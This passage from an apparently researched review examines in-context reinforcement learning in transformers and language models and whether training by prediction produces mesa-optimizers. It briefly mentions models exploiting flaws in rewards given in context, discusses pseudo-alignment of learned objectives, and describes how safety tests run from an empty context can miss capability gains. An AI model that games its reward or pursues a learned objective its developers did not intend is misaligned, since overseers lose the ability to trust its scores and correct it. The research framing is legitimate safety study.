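Scores were low on new kinds of tasks. The robot arm's best result was 0.6 for locking a door, and training had included opening and closing doors. Unlocking a door scored 0.2, hand-insert scored 0.1, and picking from a bin and closing a box both scored 0. The only perfect score among the unseen physics puzzles was for moving an arm, which three training puzzles also involved.

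With 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations in the context, the scores on door-lock, door-unlock and hand-insert rose to 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0, though the other two arm tasks stayed at 0. So the model can often copy a new skill from a demonstration even when it can't learn it by trial and error. The model also scored 0 from an empty context on five of the 45 robot-arm training tasks, but 1.0 on all five with demonstrations. Its weights already encoded the skills for those five tasks, but it didn't learn from its own attempts what to do.

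Most of the advance over the first Vintix also depends on demonstrations. When both models received them, Vintix II scored 63 percentage points higher on the unseen robot-arm tasks and 17 points higher with the robot hands. Without them, Vintix II did no better than the first model on the four new tasks for which the *Vintix* paper describes results. It scored 0.2 for unlocking a door, compared with 0.47 for the first model, and about the same as the first model for the inward door. Neither model succeeded with the bin or the kettle. The comparison is rough, because the robot arm's goals moved between episodes in the first study but stayed fixed in the second.

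Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that such models exploit well but explore poorly. As the eleven-arm bandit showed, even an ideal DPT never acts purely to gain information. Polubarov and colleagues also note that some researchers consider the unseen robot-arm tasks unrealistic to learn without extra information. More training data could still help, since Vintix II was trained on less than one step per weight, while studies of language models recommend around 20 tokens per weight.

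No result here meets the LessWrong critic's demand for a model that learns to collect keys and open boxes after training only on finding hidden places. The closest is locking a door, but the robot, its controls and the doors were all familiar from training. Vintix II has separate input and output networks for each format of observations and actions. It therefore can't process a format that was missing from training, which rules out an entirely new domain. One of the five held-out tasks for the robot hands had such a format, so the researchers had to score it as 0.

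### When the task changes during deployment

All of these tests keep the task fixed while the model learns it. Run and Ding point out that in a changing environment, old experience can become misleading. Good performance on held-out tasks doesn't show that a model can cope with this, because each test starts with an empty context and fills it with experience from a single task.

Suppose arm A of a bandit pays with probability 0.8 and arm B with 0.2, and the two swap after 100 pulls. An agent that always pulls A earns about 100 over 200 pulls. The best fixed arm would have earned the same, so the agent's ordinary regret is zero even though it missed the change completely. Dynamic regret compares each pull with the arm that is best at that moment:

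$$R_T^{\text{dyn}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu_t^*-\mu_{t,a_t}\big).$$

An agent that switched at once would earn 160, so the dynamic regret is 60.

In this example, a long memory does harm. If the agent averages all its results, its estimate for A sinks slowly from 0.8 toward 0.2 but never falls below its old estimate for B, so the averages give it no reason to switch. An agent that remembers only its last 20 pulls has dropped all the outdated evidence 20 pulls after the change. But if the arms later swap back, the long record becomes useful again, and the agent with the short memory has to start over. Run and Ding therefore argue that a model needs to judge which parts of its context still apply, and that neither age nor past success is a reliable guide. A summary like that of Ma and colleagues has the same problem, since it may preserve the very information that is out of date.

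One proposal is to measure how quickly a model recovers after a change when its context contains both old and new experience. A method meant to manage its memory should be tested on one task where old experience should be ignored and another where it becomes useful again. A model that always relies on recent experience would pass only the first test.

Some theory supports the idea that transformers trained by prediction can handle change. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer can match the best possible growth rate of dynamic regret in changing bandits. If the total amount of change is bounded, that rate is $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ pulls, so going from 1,000 to a million pulls cuts the average loss per pull to about a tenth. LinUCB's dynamic regret can grow in proportion to $T$. The transformer does better by discarding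 old data and starting afresh, and the proof sets conditions on the size of the model and the variety of its training data. Like Lin and colleagues' constructions, the proof doesn't show that models trained in practice behave this way.

*RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) describes an experiment in which a transformer agent navigated a map that changed without notice after 30 episodes. The map's size, holes, start and goal all changed. Averaged over 50 repetitions, performance dropped and then climbed back almost to its previous level, as the agent came to rely on its recent experience. But the researchers had trained this transformer by reward, so the result doesn't show whether training on prediction alone would have been enough.

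### What training by reward still does better

Reward-trained models are also ahead at learning unfamiliar tasks. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent, or AdA, by reward on a vast range of generated three-dimensional tasks. AdA could explore a new task, work out its rules and solve it within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did. None of the prediction-trained models described here has shown comparable exploration across tasks with different rules. AMAGO, another transformer, uses a long context as its memory, according to Ma and colleagues, and its whole network is trained by reinforcement learning over long sequences.

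Few studies directly compare training by prediction with training by reward. Polubarov and colleagues left AMAGO out of their tests because it learns by interacting with its environments, while their own model learns from fixed data. Beaussant and Mounsif compared their distilled Mamba models with MQL, which trains by reward and also adjusts its weights on each new task. The distilled models did better on two of the four robot tasks and clearly worse at running at an unknown speed. So training by prediction can be competitive when the new task is a familiar one with a different goal.

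## Language models that learn from rewards in the prompt

The models described so far were all trained on logs of decisions and their outcomes. Language models train mostly on ordinary text, which contains few explicit learning histories but does contain looser records of trial and error, such as forum threads in which someone tries one fix after another. A language model might therefore also learn from rewards in its prompt without special training.

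A language model's scores can rise over repeated attempts even if it isn't learning from the rewards in its prompt. A model that makes fifty attempts at a puzzle will solve it more often than one that makes a single attempt, and its earlier attempts may help even without rewards. The informative experiments therefore change or remove only the rewards.

Most of the evidence also comes from models whose training went beyond predicting text. Companies give the models they deploy further training, which usually includes reinforcement learning. If such a model makes good use of rewards in its prompt, the ability may come from that later training. Testing what prediction alone produces requires base models, which are trained only to predict text.

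### Bandits described in words

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) described a bandit problem in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and asked which arm to pull next. In the main version, one of five arms gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. They combined 32 prompt designs with different settings for output randomness.

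In more than 60 percent of 500-pull runs with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm early on and never tried it again. A longer run can't correct this, because the model gets no new evidence about an arm it doesn't pull. A few other setups failed in the opposite way, with pulls staying almost evenly spread over all five arms.

The only setup that explored reliably used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a table of each arm's pulls and average reward in place of the raw record. In a longer test with 200 pulls, GPT-4 never pulled the best arm in the second half of 3 percent of runs with the table, compared with 12 percent with the raw record. The table holds the bandit's sufficient statistics, so outside software had done part of the learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that such a summary may be hard to produce in more complex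 tasks.

### Rewards that select the examples

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), Monea, Bosselut and colleagues got much better results by using rewards to decide what went into the prompt. In one of their tasks, a model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories. After each guess, it learns only whether the guess was right. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 6.2 to 72.2 percent.

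The models learned when software deleted the wrong guesses from the prompt, but they did not learn effectively when the prompt contained every past guess marked right or wrong. The most stable method also included each right guess with a probability of only 0.1, so that the prompt kept changing and the model tried more categories.

Reward was necessary here, since accuracy hardly improved when the researchers removed or inverted it. But it affected accuracy mainly through the software that selected the examples. The resulting prompt is a list of correctly labeled questions, and learning from such a list is ordinary in-context learning. Monea and colleagues reply that nobody supplied the correct labels and that the model had to find them by exploring. The model can therefore learn from reward with the help of this software, but without it, the model has trouble learning from its mistakes.

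One reason may be that a right guess identifies the correct category, while a wrong guess rules out only one of 77. Wrong guesses also add incorrect pairs to the context, which the model tends to imitate.

The learning did not depend entirely on the meaning of the category names. In a task with 150 categories, the researchers replaced the names with arbitrary numbered labels, and Llama 3.1 8B still improved from 0.8 to 27.6 percent. Without rewards, the model did not improve on such labels.

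### Attempts and scores in one prompt

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) give the model a prompt that lists its earlier attempts at a task, including failures, with numerical rewards for each. The prompt then asks for another attempt. In one version, the instructions alternate between telling the model to try something completely different and telling it to improve on past attempts.

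They compared this method with taking the best of many independent answers, and with Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which the model critiques its own attempts in writing. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. ScienceWorld is a text-based simulation of school science experiments, and AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions. The table shows the method's scores and those of the best alternative.

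| Task | Model | Source of the reward | Attempts with rewards | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4.1 | The same model | 90% | 49% (best of many) |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-4.1 mini | The simulation | 88 points | 83 points (Self-Refine) |
| AIME | Qwen3-32B | A scoring model | 47% | 43% (Self-Refine) |
| AIME, long reasoning | Qwen3-32B | A scoring model | 80% | 83% (Self-Refine) |
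| HMMT | Qwen3-32B | A scoring model | 33% | 23% (Reflexion) |

The large gain in the Game of 24 may not come entirely from reward. A single attempt succeeded on 6 percent of puzzles. If every attempt at every puzzle had a 6 percent chance of success, fifty independent attempts would solve 95 percent of them ($1-0.94^{50}$). Independent sampling solved only 49 percent, so on many puzzles the model must keep failing in similar ways. Showing the model its earlier attempts and telling it to avoid them could help even without rewards.

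Song and colleagues tested this by asking the model for a different answer every time and leaving out the rewards. Its best answers were significantly worse than with the full method. Performance also dropped when they set all rewards to zero. Both results suggest that reward matters, but neither control isolates its effect. Requiring a new answer every time prevents the model from building on a good one, and setting every reward to zero labels even its best attempts as failures.

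In the Game of 24, the rewards also contained no outside information, because GPT-4.1 scored each step of its own solutions by how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. The method therefore gave the model extra computation on the puzzle. A true reward is often unavailable when people use a model, so *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a majority vote among the model's own answers as a stand-in for the correct answer.

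Another experiment used a reward that the model could not have computed on its own. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to reconstruct their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. Over 200 attempts this score rose to 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent samples reached 0.44 and Reflexion reached 0.46. This is better evidence of learning from reward, but the score doesn't penalize extra words, so the model could also have raised it by writing more. In general, feedback in the context can lead a model to exploit flaws in a reward instead of doing the task better.

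Song and colleagues also randomly assigned rewards of 1 or 10 to earlier attempts and measured how much attention Qwen3-32B gave each one. Attention varied with the reward in 597 of 2,048 attention heads, while chance alone would produce about 102. Of these 597 heads, 249 attended more to attempts with high rewards and 348 to those with low rewards. The reward therefore affects the model's attention, but the measurement doesn't show that the model uses the reward to choose a better answer.

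### What happens when the rewards are wrong

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls what language models do in such experiments "(apparent)" reinforcement learning. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough test of whether that caution is justified. It compared prompts with true rewards, random rewards, flipped rewards (the best attempt gets the worst score) and no rewards. The tasks were ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests a program passed.

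With Qwen-3.5-9B, all four kinds of prompt did better than sampling without earlier attempts. True rewards had no statistically significant advantage over random rewards or no rewards, and flipped rewards did only slightly worse on the programming problems. A moderate benefit from true rewards is still possible, since on one set of problems the 95 percent confidence interval for true rewards against no rewards ran from −0.056 to 0.130 in the share of tests passed.

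In a second test, the researchers gave six models the same five attempts at each programming problem and varied only the rewards. They called a result reward-sensitive if true rewards beat independent sampling, random rewards and flipped rewards. Only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem met this standard. In another 133, the model improved on independent sampling, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well as true ones.

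These counts probably make reward look less important than it is. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would still come first in at least a third of the 147 cases with improvement, or about 49. They came first in only 14, so ties must have been common, and the definition counts every tie against reward. When all versions of the prompt lead to a perfect program, the comparison can't show a benefit from reward.

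Another experiment measured how much an attempt in the prompt makes the model repeat it. For an attempt $\tau$ from the set of remembered attempts $\mathcal{M}$ at a problem $q$, the effect is

$$\Delta(\tau)=\log \pi_\theta(\tau\mid q,\mathcal{M})-\log \pi_\theta(\tau\mid q,\mathcal{M}\setminus\{\tau\}),$$

averaged over the attempt's tokens. For the worst attempt, the effect was 0.416 without rewards, which means that showing the attempt made each of its tokens about 52 percent more probable on average. With its true, low reward the effect fell to 0.360, or 43 percent. With a false label as the best attempt it rose to 0.474, or 61 percent. The reward thus pushes the model in the right direction, but even a failure with a low score becomes more likely to recur because the model has seen it.

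The position of an attempt in the prompt mattered more. When the researchers moved the best attempt to the end of the prompt, the share of new programs that copied it rose from 3 percent to more than 13 percent. Labeling every attempt a failure, or telling the model to try something else, hardly reduced copying.

On one set of programming problems, scrambled versions of earlier programs were about as useful in the prompt as the originals, with scores of 0.243 to 0.251 against 0.245. Attempts at a different problem led to a score of only 0.122. Kwon and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompting is closer to in-context learning from examples than to reinforcement learning.

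That conclusion fits the small and mid-range models they tested, but it may not extend to the strongest ones. In ScienceWorld, flipping numerical rewards made little difference to performance, but flipping rewards given as words, such as "failure" and "success", hurt performance. Rewards also helped when software used them to fill the prompt with the best attempts instead of the worst, much as the filter helped in Monea and colleagues' experiments.

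### Fine-tuning on the traces of an algorithm

The results change when language models are trained on learning histories. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small commercial model, on written records of UCB playing bandits, using the same loss as algorithm distillation. The model had to recommend videos with meaningless names in some problems and clothes with descriptive names in others.

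Without fine-tuning, the model explored little. Even with a table of averages, its share of pulls on the best arm rose only from 9.3 percent after 100 pulls to 10.7 percent after 1,000. UCB's share rose from 32.7 to 65.0 percent.

Nie and colleagues compared methods across 16 kinds of bandit by counting how often each earned significantly more reward than the others. Gemini 1.5 Flash won 27.7 percent of these comparisons when it received the raw record, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro won 45.5 percent. Fine-tuning raised Flash's win rate to 65.6 percent, still well below UCB's 90.6 percent.

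The exploration transferred to harder bandits. After training only on easy bandits with five arms, the model won 48.4 percent of comparisons on hard bandits with twenty arms. The original model won 34.0 percent, even when given a table of averages. The payout probabilities also differed from those in training, so the model could not have memorized which arm was best. But the new problems were still bandits with similar instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would explore better in a task with many states.

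A second kind of problem, recommending films to users with different tastes, was harder to learn from raw records, and the fine-tuned model won only 28.6 percent of comparisons. When the prompt also contained each film's estimated value and exploration bonus, computed by the algorithm, the model won 89.3 percent, close to the algorithm's own 96.4 percent. With those numbers, the model only has to add two values per film and choose the highest total, because outside software has already done the difficult part of the task, as it did with the table that helped GPT-4.

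### Signals that resemble reward-prediction errors

Researchers have found temporal-difference learning in the trained weights of small networks built for studying such algorithms. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for the algorithm's error signal in a large language model, Llama 3 70B, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*.

The first task has two moves per episode. The first move, left or right, leads to an apple or an orange and earns no points. The second, also left or right, earns points. A learner that considers only immediate reward has no reason to prefer either first move. Over 30 episodes, the first seven of them random, Llama 3 70B did better than chance, while the 8B version did not. A Q-learning model fitted the 70B model's choices better than a version that considered only immediate reward.

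A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a small number of active features, which are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Demircan and colleagues trained one for each of the model's 80 blocks and compared the features with the errors of a Q-learning agent. The best match had a correlation of 0.58, so it accounted for about a third of the variation in the error. A search through so many features will find some correlation by chance, so the interventions matter more.

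When the researchers set this feature to zero, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Holding the feature at a strongly negative value also weakened the later features that tracked values and errors. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation in the same block did not make the choices less like Q-learning. A similarly active feature would have made a stronger comparison, since the one they removed may have contributed little anyway.

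In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5-by-5 grid from the agents' records. Algorithm distillation trains a model on this prediction task, but Llama had not had that training. It predicted the same moves better when the record contained true rewards than when it contained random ones. Turning off four features that closely matched the error signal made its predictions significantly worse, while turning off unrelated features had little effect.

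Similar signals appeared without any reward. Llama read a sequence of words produced by a random walk through a network of 15 nodes and had to predict the next word. Some features matched the errors of an agent that uses temporal differences to learn which nodes it will visit later. Turning off the best-matching feature reduced accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent; the maximum possible accuracy was 25 percent. The signals may therefore be part of a general method for predicting sequences, which the model can also apply to rewards.

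Demircan and colleagues describe Llama as trained only to predict the next token. That is true of the base version of Llama 3 70B, but Meta also released a version trained further to follow instructions, and the researchers do not say which one they used. Unless they used the base version, the signals are not evidence of what next-token training alone produces.

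## Whether prediction alone produces learned optimization

Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a network, is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. The network it produces may also be an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that is one. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. It calls a mesa-optimizer's objective the mesa-objective. No programmer specifies this objective, and training selects whichever one gives good results on the training tasks, so the mesa-objective can differ from the loss.

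The definition concerns a system's internal structure, not its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the designer did the searching for a good shape. A program that compares every route through a maze and takes the shortest is an optimizer, while a program that follows a stored list of turns is not, even if both take the same path. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition and that researchers can see little of what happens inside a network, both of which make it hard to tell whether a given model qualifies.

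### The argument from learning histories

Algorithm distillation suggests an argument that prediction produces optimizers. The logs record a learner getting better at a task, so a model has to compute how the learner will improve to predict them accurately. Computing an improvement is optimization, so a network trained only to predict these logs will contain an optimizer. Laskin and colleagues assert that prediction requires computing the improvement when they write that the model is "forced to learn the improvement operator".

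Algorithm distillation trains a transformer on logs of an agent learning, but a transformer can also improve in context after training on logs in which no learning took place. Zisman and colleagues showed this with logs made by adding less and less noise to a fixed policy. A transformer's rising returns are therefore not evidence that it has copied a learning process.

Accurate prediction requires computing the improvement only when the prediction must be nearly perfect. In the earlier example with a slowly improving learner, estimating the learner's current skill lowered the loss about thirty times as much as predicting its next gain. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so it is likely to reach a complicated algorithm only if partial versions of that algorithm already lower the loss. Once a model has learned to estimate skill, predicting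 the improvement can lower the loss only a little further. In the same example, deleting nine out of ten episodes made this further reduction nearly a hundred times larger, so how strongly training on prediction favors an improvement operator depends on how the researchers prepare the logs.

Whether computing an improvement counts as optimization depends on the algorithm. UCB gives every arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest score. A network that did the same internally would meet the definition, though it would search through only ten options. The simple rule that may explain the Dark Room results, going back to the last rewarded place, would not qualify because it doesn't compare options.

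A3C is a harder case because it searches for a policy with a higher return through thousands of small updates, with new attempts in between. A transformer that had truly distilled A3C would search the same way. Each pass through the network would produce a slightly better policy than the one in the context, and the context would carry the result to the next pass. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers, so such a transformer should count as well. The attention maps that Laskin and colleagues published can't show whether their transformer works this way.

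Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect learned optimization that doesn't depend on what the data record. Suppose training can apply a fixed amount of optimization $P$, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. It can spend these bits on tuning the network separately for each of $N$ kinds of task, or on building a network that applies $x$ bits of optimization itself, at a cost of $f(x)$. Each task then receives

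$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x .$$

If each bit of inner optimization takes 50 bits to build, then with 10 tasks, building it leaves 5 fewer bits for tuning each task and adds only 1 bit per task, so training does better by memorizing good behavior. With 1,000 tasks, it leaves only 0.05 fewer bits for each task and still adds 1, so training does better by building an inner optimizer.

The Key-to-Door results fit this pattern, since in-context learning appeared only once there were enough training tasks. But training on many tasks favors any method that works across all of them, including returning to rewarded places, so the formula better explains why models stop memorizing than what they do instead.

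Hubinger and colleagues make a broader version of the argument from learning histories. They suggest that predicting people, who often optimize, may require a process similar to human judgment, and that a network could reuse this process for its own optimization. Algorithm distillation is a small test of that idea, in which the network predicts a reinforcement learning algorithm instead of a person.

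### Where the optimization came from

If a distilled transformer did contain an optimizer, that optimizer would presumably be a copy of the source algorithm that produced the training data. Finding it would show that prediction can transfer an optimizer from data into a network, but not that prediction can create one where none existed.

The decision-pretrained transformer explores new tasks even if its training contexts contained only random play, so it looks like a stronger case. However, its training labels are the best actions, which have to be found before training. Lee and colleagues note that where the best action is unknown, a learning algorithm, even an inefficient one, can be run on each training task to find it. The transformer learns which actions go with which evidence, so at deployment it can act well by inferring which task it faces, without repeating the search.

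DPT also explores differently from an agent that maximizes reward. Even an ideal DPT never tries an action only for the information it gives, as the eleven-arm bandit showed.

### Gradient descent inside sequence predictors

A cleaner test would leave out agents, rewards and expert labels altogether. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of number lists. In the simplest version, each list $s_{t+1}$ was the previous one multiplied by a matrix $W^*$, plus noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so a model could not memorize one and had to estimate it from the sequence so far. A good estimate is the matrix $\Phi$ that minimizes

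$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2 ,$$

the total squared error of predicting each past item from the one before.

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of linear attention can take a gradient descent step on this error, much as in the LinUCB construction. When they trained such a layer on next-item prediction alone, it learned this step almost exactly. Its weights had the predicted structure, and its loss equaled that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting point. In a six-layer network, they could replace the 3,200 weights of each attention head with 16 numbers with almost no drop in performance.

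Besides taking gradient steps, the six layers rescale the inputs so that a single step lands closer to the best $\Phi$. Von Oswald and colleagues derived a method of this kind from theory, and its error fell with sequence length in nearly the same way as the network's. The agreement is more convincing because they tuned the method for its own performance, not to match the network.

The evidence for ordinary transformers, with softmax attention and other standard parts, is less direct. The first layer joined each item with the one before it, giving later layers the pairs they need for the regression. Linear decoders predicted the next item more accurately from each successive layer. When each item was a long enough list of numbers, replacing any one attention layer after the first with a linear one made little difference to the loss. Seven-layer transformers also performed about as well as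 seven steps of the theoretical method, including on sequences with hidden variables or nonlinear rules.

These networks only partly fit the definition by Hubinger and colleagues. They reduce a recognizable objective, but each layer applies a formula rather than generating candidates and comparing their scores. Von Oswald and colleagues also designed a new attention layer that uses a formula to compute the best $\Phi$ for this objective in one step, without search. But if gradient descent counts as search when it trains a network, it should also count when it runs across a network's layers. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their result as a toy model of mesa-optimization and say that more work is needed outside their controlled setting.

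The inner objective in these networks is prediction error, with no reward involved. In a further experiment, on a task this objective doesn't fit, the researchers gave a trained transformer pairs of inputs and answers, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, where each answer was its input multiplied by a fixed matrix and the inputs were unrelated. The network had never trained on such problems. Its error increased with more examples at first, then fell as they accumulated. It did worse than it could have because it treated every neighboring pair as an example, so it also tried to predict each new input from the previous answer, although the two were unrelated. The researchers reduced this problem considerably by adding a special separator, tuned for the purpose, after each pair.

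This resembles what Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment, where an inner objective fits the training tasks but not new ones. Their example is an agent that learns to go to red objects because every door in its training mazes was red. The regression case is harmless, but it shows that an objective learned purely from prediction can carry over to a task where it is wrong.

### The 2020 dispute over spontaneous learning

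A similar question had divided readers of LessWrong in 2020. The post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* presented recurrent networks trained by reward, like those of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, as a case of one learning algorithm giving rise to another. It became one of the site's most highly rated posts on AI alignment.

A commenter objected that the result followed from basic theory. The best policy in a bandit has to take past rewards into account, and reinforcement learning often finds nearly optimal policies for simple problems, so a network trained on bandits will base its choices on past rewards. The commenter argued that anyone who knew this should not have changed their mind about mesa-optimization. The post's author replied that experienced researchers had presented the finding as new, and found it hard to imagine how a network could quickly find its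 way through unfamiliar mazes without doing something like search.

The commenter answered that good behavior can't show whether a network searches, since the network may have stored what to do. Broadening "search" to include all fast learning doesn't help, because it makes every generally intelligent system a mesa-optimizer by definition, which no experiment can make more or less likely. Hubinger agreed that the networks were not new evidence of mesa-optimization, although the 2019 paper had called this line of work the closest existing research to mesa-optimization.

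Part of the disagreement was about words, because "conditioning on observations" and "a separate learning algorithm" can describe the same thing. The commenter accepted both as descriptions of what the networks did. *Meta-learned models of cognition* cites results showing that training across many tasks can produce Bayes-optimal learning algorithms, and a Bayesian agent learns by conditioning. For example, when one reward from arm A raises the agent's probability that A is better from 0.5 to 0.8, the agent has learned by conditioning on an observation.

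The commenter's argument also applies to prediction. The best possible predictor of a learning history uses the rewards in that history, so in-context improvement is unsurprising if training gets close to that predictor. But theory alone doesn't establish that it will. Training on 18 Key-to-Door tasks didn't get close, and although weights that implement UCB-VI exist, gradient descent may not find them. It was therefore informative that the networks von Oswald and colleagues trained learned to perform a step of gradient descent, even though theory had already shown that this was possible.

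### Why an imitator can be faster than its source

The distilled transformers learned faster than exact imitation of their training logs would predict, but much of the difference comes from how Laskin and colleagues recorded and subsampled those logs. This makes the faster learning weaker evidence that the transformers were optimizing for reward as well as imitating.

A short context window could also make an imitator improve faster. Suppose a source's chance of success rises steadily from 0 to 100 percent over the first half of its log and stays there for the second half. The model's context contains only the last four episodes, with no indication of how far into the log they are. After four failures, the best prediction is a 17 percent chance of success in the next episode. After three failures and then a success, it is 33 percent, and after four successes it is 97 percent.

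If the source succeeds by luck while its success rate is 5 percent, its rate in the next episode is still about 5 percent. The long run of earlier failures falls outside the model's context window, so after a lucky success the model imitates a more advanced learner. Starting from four failures, it gets four successes in a row after about 32 episodes on average. If the source's success rate takes 1,000 episodes to rise, the source needs roughly 350 to get four in a row. This calculation leaves out how the model locates the goal, but it shows that an imitator can overtake its source without any preference for reward.

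The two explanations make different predictions about longer windows. If short memory causes the speed, a model that sees more of the history should slow down toward the source's pace. If the model is biased toward reward, more evidence should help it. Results are mixed. A shorter context sped up learning on one of Beaussant and Mounsif's robot tasks, but another task required a very long context. The cleanest test would use complete logs from single agents and a window that covers the whole history. If a transformer still learned faster than its source, it would not be imitating the source faithfully.

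### Learner, algorithm or objective

These results can support three conclusions about a model, each requiring more evidence than the last. The weakest is that the model behaves like a learner. Its returns on new tasks must rise with experience, and the rise must depend on the rewards. Algorithm distillation and the DPT have produced this behavior within the task families used in training.

To conclude that a model runs a learning algorithm, researchers need to find quantities inside it that work like the algorithm's estimates, show that new rewards update them as the algorithm would, and show that altering them changes the model's actions. Analyses of the weights of small networks trained for prediction or value estimation come close to this standard. For transformers trained on learning histories, the evidence is still mostly behavioral.

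The claim that the model has its own objective is stronger still. It requires the model to represent reward or return and use it to choose actions, even where the source algorithm would have acted differently. One test is to end the training logs while the source algorithm still performs poorly. A model that only imitates the source should stop improving at about that level, while one with its own reward objective should keep improving if it can.

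Tarasov and colleagues came close to running this test when they trained on only the first third of each learning history. Algorithm distillation stayed far below expert play, as expected from imitation. Zisman and colleagues' transformer did much better than the best play in its logs. This seems to be evidence against imitation, but the transformer could have improved on the logs by filtering out their random moves, without representing reward as a goal.

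Another test would train a model on the logs of a source algorithm designed to minimize reward. If the model began acting to increase reward, that would be hard to explain unless it had its own objective.

### What follows for conditioning predictive models

A model doesn't need its own objective to become more capable during use. This matters for the AI safety proposal in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which treats language models as predictors of the world. On this view, a prompt works like an observation, and the model outputs what would probably come next in a world where someone had observed it. Users could get useful work from a powerful model by choosing prompts that lead it to predict capable people, but should avoid prompts that lead it to predict other AI systems, which might be dangerous.

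Hubinger and colleagues discuss a safeguard called "ask for less", which means never requesting work beyond what people would be likely to produce. In-context reinforcement learning makes this limit harder to keep. Suppose the context contains three attempts at a task, with scores of 40, 50 and 60. A predictor trained on many records of learning may continue with an attempt that scores about 70. That attempt goes into the context, and the next may score 80. Each request is for only a small gain, but the sequence can pass any human's level without a change to the prompt or the weights.

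A model's competence can change with its context even when its weights are fixed. On five robot-arm tasks, Vintix II failed when it started with an empty context but succeeded when given demonstrations. A safety test that always starts with an empty context would miss such a difference.

A record of rapid progress can also change what a predictor infers about the record's source. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by people in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. Hubinger and colleagues warn that feeding a model's outputs back to it makes this problem worse, because people are less likely to produce a year's worth of research overnight than over a year. Suppose a predictor starts with a 1 in 10,000 probability that a hidden AI is producing the record and could produce anything in it. If people alone had only a one-in-ten chance of reaching each further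 stage of progress, the probability of the hidden AI would rise to 9 percent after three stages, 50 percent after four and 91 percent after five, at which point the model would mostly be predicting an AI's output.

To avoid this, Hubinger and colleagues suggest splitting work into separate runs that don't receive each other's outputs. In-context reinforcement learning can't be split this way because the agent has to see its own earlier attempts.

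They describe another difficulty with feeding a model's outputs back into its context. If the model recognizes that it wrote the text there, the most accurate continuation is whatever it would write next, so any output is a correct prediction. This could happen when the context is a record of the model's own attempts. The loss would then no longer indicate whether the model continues with better work, worse work or something unrelated.

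Several things limit the danger. A good predictor learns that learners level off, and the distilled transformers of Laskin and colleagues ended slightly below their sources. Language models often repeat earlier attempts, even failed ones, instead of improving on them. Clearing the context removes everything the model learned there, whereas changes to the weights are much harder to undo. If a model keeps its context, developers could test its competence after long use as well as at the start, and check whether its scores are still rising when the test ends.

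### Whether the gains are too small to matter

The LessWrong critic of algorithm distillation expects abilities learned in context to remain negligible compared with those learned in training. In a reply about two years after the original post, the critic noted that spending on training had also grown a great deal. The critic expected inference-time computation to matter, perhaps a lot, but didn't think in-context reinforcement learning was an especially efficient way to use it.

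Work from 2025 and 2026 weakens one reason for this view, that old observations keep dropping out of the context. Models such as Vintix and recurrent algorithm distillation can use much longer histories, but longer memory has not yet produced large gains on unfamiliar tasks. Vintix II learned little from its own attempts at new robot-arm tasks, which supports the critic's estimate for models trained by prediction.

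Language models gained more from repeated attempts, as in the Game of 24. But Kwon, Koh and colleagues found that true rewards had no significant advantage over random ones, so the gains may come mainly from the extra computation. This is close to what the critic predicted, though stronger models may use rewards better.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned new tasks about as quickly as people did, which is the clearest evidence that learning in context can be powerful. But unlike Vintix II, it was trained to maximize reward, and it had far more training tasks, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the number of tasks.
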